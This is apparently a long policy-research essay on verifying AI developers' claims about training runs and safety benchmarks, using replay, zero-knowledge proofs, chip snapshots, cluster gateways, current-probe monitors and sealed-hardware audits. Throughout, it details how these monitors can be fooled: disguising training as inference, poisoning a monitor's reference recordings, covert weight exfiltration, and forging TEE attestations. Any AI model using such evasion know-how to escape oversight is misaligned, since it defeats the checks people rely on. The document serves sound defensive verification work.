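When the verifier repeats whole intervals, k is the number of false intervals, however many false steps each contains. Su and colleagues' run of a million steps has 500 intervals, of which the committee repeats 25. If a contractor puts 500 false steps into one interval, the committee has a 5 per cent chance of repeating it. If the contractor instead puts one in each interval, every interval the committee repeats will contain a false step, though the error from a single step may be too small to exceed the tolerance.

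A verifier can improve these odds by always repeating the segments where tampering would be most useful, such as the last ones before release, and choosing the rest at random. Changes made after the last recorded step are easy to catch because the released weights would not match the record.

Penalties can also make up for a low chance of detection. In OVIG, the contractor pays a deposit and loses it if a check fails. Suppose a cheat is worth $1 million to the contractor and saves no computing, and checks catch it 5 per cent of the time but wrongly reject honest work 0.5 per cent of the time. By Su and colleagues' formula, the deposit and the job's fee must together exceed 0.95 × $1 million / (0.05 − 0.005), or about $21 million. This may deter a contractor who wants to save money. A developer that expects to gain billions from hiding a dangerous capability would have to face a far larger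 penalty, and an honest developer would risk the same penalty from a false alarm.

### Proving every step without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. A developer could commit to two checkpoints and a dataset, then prove that the declared program turns the first checkpoint into the second, without revealing the weights or the data. The proof covers every step, so five false steps would be as easy to catch as 500. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's chips or a committee.

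The obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review from November, reports 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, the company's 30-hour run would take more than three years to prove on the same number of accelerators. The measurements are for training a small adapter, and proving updates to all of a model's weights would presumably take longer.

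Proving is slow because accelerators are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fits on one accelerator only because the prover handles the layers one at a time. Checking a finished proof takes from a few milliseconds to a few seconds.

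*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure of 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list the size of that paper's model as not reported, so the comparison is difficult. The time needed may well fall as engineers design hardware for the purpose. According to Liu and Sharma, a 2026 proposal by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang for proofs of frontier training is a formal sketch with dedicated hardware.

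*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving something narrower. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the checkpoint gets on it. The developer can't tune the model to the auditor's text because the weights are already fixed. On passages of 512 tokens, proving the main parts of the score calculation took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proving time does not depend on how long the developer trained the model.

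For a safety evaluation, this could be more useful than a proof of training. An auditor could measure how likely a private model is to give a set of refusals without seeing its weights. The proof would not reveal what data the developer used, and it could expose a backdoor only if the auditor happened to include the input that triggers it. A customer who reaches the model over the internet would also need evidence that the company is running the checkpoint it committed to.

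## Finding computing that was never declared

Replay and zero-knowledge proofs both start from a record that the developer chose to submit. Suppose the small company kept its 8 accelerators running throughout the week it trained its model. That makes 8 × 168 = 1,344 accelerator hours, and its signed manifests cover 240 of them. Every signature is valid and every replay succeeds, but the company could have trained a different model in the other 1,104 hours. To rule that out, a verifier needs evidence about those hours from a source other than the developer.

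Regulators mostly lack such evidence. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to check that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Cloud providers' billing records would help only where developers rent their computers.

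### Snapshots from inside the chips

One of the first detailed proposals for closing this gap came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). It has three steps:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each accelerator pauses the chip and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. It stores the hash where the developer can't change it.
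2. Inspectors pick a random sample of the developer's chips. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
3. For each hash, the developer must supply a training transcript that leads to those weights, and the verifier tests the transcript by replaying parts of it.

A hidden run would leave snapshot hashes that don't match any declared transcript. The snapshots have to come at random times, because otherwise the developer could load harmless weights just before each one.

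Every chip in a large run holds part of the same model, so the inspectors need to find only one of them. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for 30 days on a forbidden run. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a chance of 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent, of recording at least one in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence with probability q = 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, and s inspections find at least one such chip with probability

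1 − (1 − q)ˢ

The inspectors must examine about 240 chips to have a 90 per cent chance of success. If the run had used 10,000 chips, examining 24 would be enough.

Monitoring the whole world would take far more inspections. With ten million H100s (an Nvidia accelerator) in use, Shavit calculates that about 77,000 inspections a year would catch runs of roughly 10²⁵ operations. Catching runs the size of GPT-3's, about a thirtieth as large, would take 2.4 million. If chips were three times as fast, the 77,000 would rise to 232,000, because a developer would need fewer chips for the same run. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The assumption of ten million chips may already be out of date, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,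 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023.

The calculation also covers only runs at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't show that the run exceeded it, since the developer could have stopped there.

The more serious difficulty is that the developer has the chips in its own building. Shavit expects that a skilled owner could defeat a chip's protections, but argues that most methods would leave physical damage for an inspector to find. Attacks through software flaws, like the one on the Pixel phones, leave no such damage. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion.

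Scientists also use the same chips for other work, such as climate modeling. Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish that work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the developer lets the verifier monitor, and a hidden training run could use the others.

### A gateway on every cable

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a design that doesn't depend on the developer's chips. It puts a gateway on every cable between a computing cluster and the outside world. A developer normally trains a model in order to use it, so the weights or the model's answers eventually have to leave the cluster.

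The gateway first removes places in outgoing data where the developer could hide a message. It overwrites unused or freely chosen parts of each packet's header, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible. Some replacement values must be random. To generate these, the developer and the verifier each commit to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two numbers, so neither side can choose the result.

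The gateway then hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stores the contents. Optical splitters on the fibre give each side its own copy of the signal, so the developer can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered the hashes. Neither side therefore has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

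Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. For each one, the developer must produce the data and show, inside a secure facility, that a declared job generated it. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of exposing at least one false record. Unlike a transparency log, the gateway commits the developer to everything that crosses the cable.

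Some information could still get out. As in a replay of training, the verifier has to tolerate slight deviations when it repeats a model's answers, and a developer could use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues work out the worst case for 200,000 accelerators that each generate 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, sending a one-terabyte model out of the building would take less than three days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable could remove most of this channel's capacity, and some developers have already released software that does this. A developer could also send messages by faking hardware failures, but only at about 1,000 bits a day, which is far too slow to send a model.

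Nobody has yet built the gateway and tested it against attackers. The gateway requires guards or cameras to make sure data has no other way out, such as a radio transmitter or signals on the power line.

Even a perfect gateway would not stop a hidden run whose results stay inside. For example, a developer could distil a secret large model into a smaller, declared one. A careful verifier might notice that the smaller model's training text came neither through the gateway nor from a declared job. But if the large model ran in a separate, undeclared building, its text would come in through the gateway and look like a purchased dataset.

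### Recognising training from a chip's electric current

To find work whose results never leave, a verifier has to observe the chips while they run. Accelerators report their power use and temperature, but the developer's software reads those figures and could invent them or replay old ones. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used a current probe clamped around the supply cable of one H200, a successor to the H100. It recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

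A classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that had not been in its training data. Training is recognisable mainly because each update to the weights causes a brief dip in power that inference lacks. This could narrow Shavit's exemption. If a developer says some of its chips run only climate models, a probe could check whether those chips are being used for training.

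Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. For each disguise, they trained the classifier on the other three and tested it on the one left out. It detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, which mixed small LoRA updates into ordinary inference. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote the rule after seeing the disguise, and a developer wouldn't show the verifier its disguise in advance. However, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary full fine-tuning.

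Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the declared work and flagged anything that looked different, so there was no need to anticipate disguises. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts, generating answers or sitting idle on one H200. A program learned the usual pattern of current in these three states and scored each five-second window by how unusual it was. Kimpson used a second set of recordings to set a threshold that 5 per cent of declared windows would exceed. An alarm began when three of five successive windows were above the threshold.

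When these reference recordings were complete, the check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and spent only 28 minutes answering requests. The check raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, though a test that short can't rule out a true rate of up to six an hour.

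An incomplete reference ruined the check, sometimes without any sign of trouble:

| Reference recordings | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Caught all 188 episodes | One false alarm |
| No idle time in either set | Caught, but often because the alarm was already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Idle time only in the set that fixes the threshold | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms |

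The second failure is obvious to anyone watching the monitor, but the third is dangerous because the monitor appears to be working. The program had never been trained on idle time, so it scored the idle recordings as unusual, and those scores pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training.

A developer could cause this failure deliberately by training a model while the verifier makes the recordings. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, and the monitor then missed every window of the best-disguised run. The verifier therefore has to control what the chips do during the recordings. It can also test the monitor by running some undisguised training. This would have exposed the third case in the table, where the monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of such training. It wouldn't have exposed the added 90 seconds, because undisguised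 training still scored above the raised threshold. The verifier therefore has to test the monitor on training that resembles the disguised training it is worried about.

Even a working monitor can't distinguish hidden training from undisguised training or non-AI programs. All three scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so an alarm means only that the chip ran something undeclared. The rules would have to require developers to declare everything they run, and someone would have to investigate each alarm. That could become burdensome at a company that serves dozens of models under changing loads, since the reference must cover all of them. Kimpson tested one model, with 168 million parameters, on one chip.

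### How much work can hide in a signed total

A simpler check is to add up the hours. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training. Real runs achieve only part of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The part they achieve is called utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs

0.40 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour

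A run of 10²⁵ operations therefore takes 10²⁵ / (1.42 × 10¹⁸), or about 7.0 million H100-hours. On 10,000 chips, that is 29 days.

Now suppose a cloud provider signs a statement that the developer used 7.0 million hours. The signature is genuine and the hours are correct, but the verifier doesn't know the utilisation and can only say that it was probably between 35 and 45 per cent:

| True utilisation | Operations in 7.0 million hours |
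|---|---|
| 35% | 0.875 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 1.000 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 1.125 × 10²⁵ |

The developer could declare a run of 0.875 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the EU's threshold, and explain that its software was slow. If the software actually reached 45 per cent utilisation, the declared run needed only 5.5 million hours, and the developer could have performed another 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the other 1.5 million. Shavit puts the training of PaLM, Google's largest language model of 2022, at 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations, so a run of almost that size could go undetected if utilisation is uncertain by five percentage points either way.

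The verifier could refuse to believe in slow software. Baker and colleagues propose assuming a high utilisation and calculating how many hours the declared work explains:

hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

If the verifier assumes 45 per cent, a developer that honestly declares 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent can explain only 6.2 million of its 7.0 million hours. It would appear to be hiding almost 800,000 hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such developers make their software more efficient, perhaps with compensation.

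Replaying part of the run on similar machines would give a better estimate of utilisation. If that narrowed the range to between 39 and 41 per cent, the most computing the developer could hide would fall to 5 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than it took to train Chinchilla. But the developer supplies the software for the replay and could hand over a slower version than the one it used. No plausible estimate of utilisation would be precise enough to expose a secret evaluation, because a few hundred test questions take so little computing.

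Electricity seems a promising way to settle the matter, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a developer could hide from a perfectly accurate meter. The total energy is

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r₁ and r₂ are the energy used per operation of each kind, and E₀ is the energy the machine uses for everything else. The meter measures only the total energy, E.

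The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers in it. Multiplying zeros, for example, switches fewer transistors. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, 100 trillion 16-bit operations used between 110 and 219 joules. A developer can choose numbers that need only 110 joules and let the verifier believe that the work needed 219. The 8-bit operations that use the least energy need about 0.51 joules per trillion, so the remaining 109 joules could power more than 200 trillion hidden ones, if the chip had time to perform them.

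With limits on time and an allowance for E₀, Kimpson and colleagues arrive at these upper bounds, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work, as a share of the chip's 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work was 16-bit | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model calculations they measured | 0.071 |
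| The chip was warm and busy throughout | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It is a worst case that real schedules may never reach, but Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without changing the total energy. The second figure requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed during the run, and no independent way to measure it is ready for use. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the bound stays near 1 if the verifier doesn't know the clock speed. The third figure depends on what the developer is trying to hide, which the verifier can only guess.

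If these shares also held for H100s, the meter alone would be much less informative than the count of hours. At full speed, the chips in the example could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 7.0 million hours, and 1.16 times that is 2.9 × 10²⁵. Only in the last two rows is the amount of computing that could go undetected smaller than the 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations that could be hidden within the range of utilisation. The comparison is rough, because that range assumes a limit on how efficient the developer's software can be, while the energy calculation assumes the chip can run at full speed.

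### What the verifier has to combine

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that a verifier must check:

- The declared work really took place as described.
- It complied with the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no secret data centres.

They point out that a developer will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so the system detects cheating about as well as its weakest part does.

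The count of hours shows why the first and third claims depend on each other. A developer that wants to explain away 1.5 million hours can invent declared work, such as by claiming it ran the same job twice or by submitting a program full of calculations it never performed. The verifier has to replay some of the declared work and examine its code to find what was invented. But even the most thorough replay would be no use without a measurement of everything else the chips did.

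For the fourth claim, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. Shavit likewise relies on the most advanced chips coming from very few manufacturers. These approaches don't help much with chips whose location nobody recorded when they were sold.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. The three technical ones are security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors for power and other physical signals, which they combine with replay. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, but that governments could start whistleblower programmes fairly soon. A large AI project employs hundreds of people, and any of them might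 know about a run missing from the records. A developer could respond by telling very few people what a run is for, so it is hard to know how well whistleblowing would work.

Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also published in July 2025. They propose specialised verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre where the parties can analyse confidential records. They judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort.

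The two reports differ on how small a site can be and still matter. Baker and colleagues focus on computing that uses thousands of chips for months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread a large run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover those too. Their assumption is safer for a treaty that must last for years, but it would greatly increase the number of buildings to find and equip.

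### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Several of these proposals borrow from nuclear safeguards, the inspections the IAEA uses to check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Shavit notes that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, much as the same chips can train a harmless model or a forbidden one. In both cases the inspector has to find out how the equipment was used.

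Baker and colleagues borrow an arrangement from the IAEA. Inspectors would read the measuring devices' logs at the data centre, under the owner's supervision, so the devices wouldn't have to send anything out of the building. The owner could open a random sample of the devices to check them for hidden functions.

Signatures would be more useful here than on the developer's own records. If the verifier supplies a power meter that signs its readings, the developer can't alter them without causing a detectable mismatch. C2PA's format would work for this, but so would a simpler one. The developer could still bypass the meter with an extra cable, so Baker and colleagues want inspectors to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

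Kimpson also compares an alarm from the current monitor to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation. Kimpson likens the reference recordings to the template in warhead verification, a genuine warhead that inspectors compare others against. The hard part is showing that the template itself is genuine. Kimpson's monitor had a similar weakness, as it failed when the reference contained training.

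In one way, computing is harder to inspect than uranium. A country's declared uranium should still be there for inspectors to measure again when they return, but accelerator hours leave only records. A verifier who wants independent evidence about a training run must therefore have instruments in place before it starts.

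## Safety benchmarks run inside sealed hardware

An outsider can observe a safety test much more easily than a training run. The small company took 30 hours to train its model, but the finished model can answer 100 requests in a few minutes, and a verifier who doubts the result can ask for another test. The closest AI equivalent to a camera that signs a photograph as it takes it is a test run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the hardware can sign the score as soon as the program computes it, before an employee can alter it.

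*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, describes such a system and reports a trial of it. The system is meant for an auditor and a developer who don't trust each other. The developer won't share its weights because the auditor could copy the model, and the auditor won't share the test questions because the developer could train the model on the answers. The computer may belong to a third party.

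### From a sealed test to a signed score

Suppose an outside auditor wants to put its own 100 requests to the company's checkpoint 3. The test would go like this:

1. The TEE starts a program whose source code is public. The program creates a new pair of keys, and the hardware signs an attestation that contains a measurement of the program and the new public key.
2. The company checks the attestation and sends in its weights, encrypted so that only the TEE can read them. The auditor does the same with its questions and with the code that asks them and marks the answers.
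3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the auditor's code and the model from interfering with the rest of the program. Only one overall score comes out.
4. The hardware signs a statement about the test, and the program publishes it in a transparency log.

If k is the signing key of the TEE's maker and m is the measurement of the program, the statement looks roughly like this:

A = Sign(k, [m, H(W₃), H(test), 98 of 100])

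H(test) covers both the questions and the marking code. Anyone can rebuild the program from its published source and check that the result matches m.

In the paper's pseudocode, the hardware signs the hashes of the model and the test, but the program publishes the score separately, so someone could put a different score next to a genuine signature. This is probably a slip, because according to the paper's text the signed statement covers the score too. An engineer who copies the pseudocode would need to have the hardware sign the score along with the hashes.

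When the company signed its own evaluation report, the verifier had to trust the company's count of 98 refusals. Here a false score would require a mistake in the marking code or a break in the TEE. The Nikon camera signed a picture from elsewhere, but in this design the program that produces the score also requests the signature, so no one can substitute another number between the two steps.

The company still chooses which weights to submit for testing, and it could submit a milder model than the one it sells. The protocol therefore has the company serve its model from a TEE as well. The program there fetches the audit statement from the log, hashes the weights the company loads, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement. A user can check all this before sending a prompt. Each answer comes with a signed statement of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit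 score.

This would help customers who use a model over the internet and so can't hash the weights themselves. A user who received a dangerous answer could also prove to a regulator that the audited model had given it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident to show that the car's model had been audited. The check would also reveal when a company had released the wrong version by mistake.

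However, the hash identifies the weights, not the product around them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent once a developer connects it to tools and a memory. The company could have the bare model tested and then sell the agent, and the hashes would still match. To cover the agent, the auditor would have to load its software into the TEE and include that software's hash in the statement.

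The same applies to the grader. Many safety tests use a second AI model to mark the answers, and a lenient grader would raise the score. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for a funding agency that uses a model to score applications. The record contains hashes of the application, a measurement of the model and its scoring rubric, the result, and the time. A safety audit could record its grader this way. Bicakci notes that remote attestation certifies only that the declared model and rubric processed the unaltered input, and "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

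### What the trial cost, and which model it tested

The Cambridge team built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, and used it to test Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages from real users, including a few attempts to get around a model's safety training). They then repeated the tests without a TEE, on ordinary processors and on a GPU.

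| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct answers (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
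| Toxic answers (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the TEE costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. Their table supports the first figure (5.80 / 2.61 ≈ 2.2), but 21.7 is the ratio between ordinary processors without a TEE and the GPU (2.61 / 0.12). The TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12).

Most of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU. Sealing the test in a TEE made the same four cores only 10 per cent slower, and the price doubled because the team had to rent a larger machine.

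For a short test, paying 48 times as much is still affordable. If the model gives 100 answers of 250 tokens each, the sealed test costs $1.45 and takes just under four hours, compared with 3 cents and two minutes on the GPU. Tests of AI agents are much longer. One that generated 10 million tokens would cost $580 and take 63 days on one sealed machine, compared with $12 and 14 hours on the GPU.

Newer hardware should remove most of this difference. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with their own TEE support to reduce the overhead to a factor of about five, though at the time such protection did not extend across several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs, so a model too large for one GPU can now run in a TEE. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel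 TDX* (2026) tested two models, the larger with 30 billion parameters, on a single protected GPU. It concludes that the arrangement is workable, but that users would notice the delay and operators need to measure the overhead for each model.

The trial's use of a compressed model is a more serious limitation than its cost. The TEE had little memory, so the team reduced the model's 8 billion weights from 16 bits each to 4, shrinking them from 16 gigabytes to roughly 4. Compression changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the signed score applies to the compressed model. If the company sells the full model, its hash won't match the one in the audit statement.

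An optional first step in the protocol deals with the mismatch. The TEE itself compresses the model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. Schnabl and colleagues argue that others can then accept the audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation for the full one. The link proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

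The trial gives limited evidence on that question. The compressed model in the TEE scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the full model on the GPU, which the team attributes to the lower precision and to a difference in how much text the model could take in. On ToxicChat, the compressed model gave 12 toxic answers out of 500 (2.4 per cent) and the full model gave 13 (2.6 per cent). With so few toxic answers, the compressed model's true rate could plausibly be from 1.4 to 4.1 per cent. A test of this size would usually fail to detect a difference even if the full model gave toxic answers 50 per cent more often than the compressed one.

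A dishonest developer might also train the full model so that compressing it makes it more cautious. An auditor worried about this should insist on testing the full model in a TEE with enough memory to hold it.

The multiple-choice results also show how much a signed score can depend on the marking code. The program couldn't read about one in ten of the sealed model's answers, for example because the model had ignored the instruction to reply with a single letter. Counting these answers as wrong gives 51.4 per cent, and leaving them out gives 57.4 per cent. The hardware would sign either figure. H(test) fixes which rule the auditor used, but a reader who can't see the auditor's code can't tell which rule that was.

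### When the developer has the machine in its own building

A developer could rent the machine for the test from a cloud provider, as Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge did. They acknowledge that everyone involved then has to trust the maker of the TEE, in their case Amazon. A frontier developer would probably prefer to use its own data centre, so that its weights never leave the building. The verifier would then be relying on a chip held by the company being examined.

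TEE makers did not design their products for this situation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's TEE, explains that the design treats the host's software as hostile but assumes the host won't physically attack the hardware. In a cloud, the same company normally controls both, so the customer has to trust it with the hardware but not with the software.

Schnabl and colleagues were more optimistic, writing that a TEE's encrypted memory would keep out physical attackers too. Later in 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs. Two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with an older type of memory. The third, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), also worked on the latest machines from Intel and AMD. The paper reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

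The researchers obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key they could produce a valid attestation for software that had never run in a TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of their forgeries contained a nonsensical measurement and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running AI programs with no protection, and could present another computer's attestation as their own. SecurityWeek reports that NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on the TEE in the main processor, so an attack on the processor also breaks the GPU's attestation. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how secure the rest of NVIDIA's system is. The security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

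A developer with a stolen attestation key could sign a statement that its model had refused 100 of 100 requests in a test that never took place. The measurement and both hashes in the statement would be correct. Someone who breaks into a TEE may also be able to read its contents, including the auditor's secret questions.

The chip makers say their products do not promise to stop attacks of this kind. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's earlier position on physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, and AMD gave the same answer to another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD has sometimes done more than this policy requires, as in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which announces extra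 protection against a flaw that an attacker could exploit only with physical access. However, Intel has indicated that no update can repair the underlying weakness in its existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The vendors' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the provider would gain little and risk a lot by breaking into them. Schneier's objection seems right when the host is the company whose safety results are in question. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the TEE.fail attack outside research, but a developer whose model is about to fail a test has a stronger motive to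 use it than most hosts have had.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 software attack that lets a malicious cloud host forge attestations for AMD's TEE. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another software attack, which extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of the first processors to support that TEE. A verifier should therefore refuse attestations from chips with known flaws of this kind, even if the signatures are valid.

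### Who should keep the machine?

Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that TEE users began to adopt after their research. One is to check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, and the other is to accept attestations only from listed processors in known, guarded places. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes endorsement by an organisation as a defence against physical attacks, notes that such attacks are harder to carry out in a guarded data centre. But guards employed by the developer will not stop it from getting to the machines.

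The auditor could keep the machine instead, but an auditor that broke the TEE could copy the developer's weights, which may be worth billions of dollars for a frontier model. An independent cloud provider is a better choice if both sides trust it, though several of the largest providers have invested in the developers they would be hosting.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on TEEs from several makers. If a verifier requires all the results to agree, a forger would have to break every TEE to deceive them. But each TEE receives a copy of the weights and the questions, so a thief has to break only one to steal them, and a developer may well refuse to take that risk.

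It may be more practical to keep the machine in the developer's building under joint guard. Testing one model might take only a few machines and a few days, so two inspectors and a camera could watch them. The guard would have to begin well before the test, because a developer that had already extracted a chip's attestation key could use it later on any computer. The verifier could buy the machines itself, record which chips they contain, keep them sealed until the test, and accept signatures only from those chips.

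The host can also switch a machine off at any time, as Asad and colleagues point out, so a developer could interrupt a test that seemed to be going badly. The auditor would at least know, because it has to resend its questions for each attempt.

Joint guards could not protect the last part of the protocol, in which users check that they are talking to the model the auditor tested. A popular model may run on thousands of machines for a year or more, and technicians have to open some of them for repairs. One stolen key might be enough to convince users that a different model was the tested one. An attested score from a closely guarded test would therefore be good evidence about the tested weights, but much weaker evidence that customers receive them. A verifier could also sample the answers customers receive and compare them with answers from a guarded copy of the tested model.

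### Few evaluation results carry any signature

In September 2026 Ansari compared what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer for monitoring and checking the use of their AI models. All except Anthropic had a service that tests a model and reports the result, but none of these services signed its results. A customer could therefore change the score before passing the report to a regulator. OpenAI had scheduled its service to close on 30 November.

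The companies can already produce ordinary signatures. Anthropic and Google both sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back. Any of the four could sign a score in a C2PA custom assertion or an in-toto test record, but anyone verifying the signature would still have to trust the company to report the score honestly.

Ansari puts cryptographically attested evaluation results in a category that needs roughly five to ten more years of research. That seems long, given that the Cambridge prototype produced such results in 2025. Ansari also estimates that the companies could serve models from TEEs within two or three years, and finds that product decisions rather than a lack of technology are holding this back. A cooperative developer could probably offer attested test results on a similar timescale, since producing them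 takes much the same hardware. Bicakci notes that Microsoft, which was not in the comparison, already has a service that runs a language model in a TEE and lets customers verify which version is approved.

The longer estimate is more plausible for a system that has to withstand attacks by the machine's owner. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing deployed AI models and found none adequate against a company with the resources of a state.

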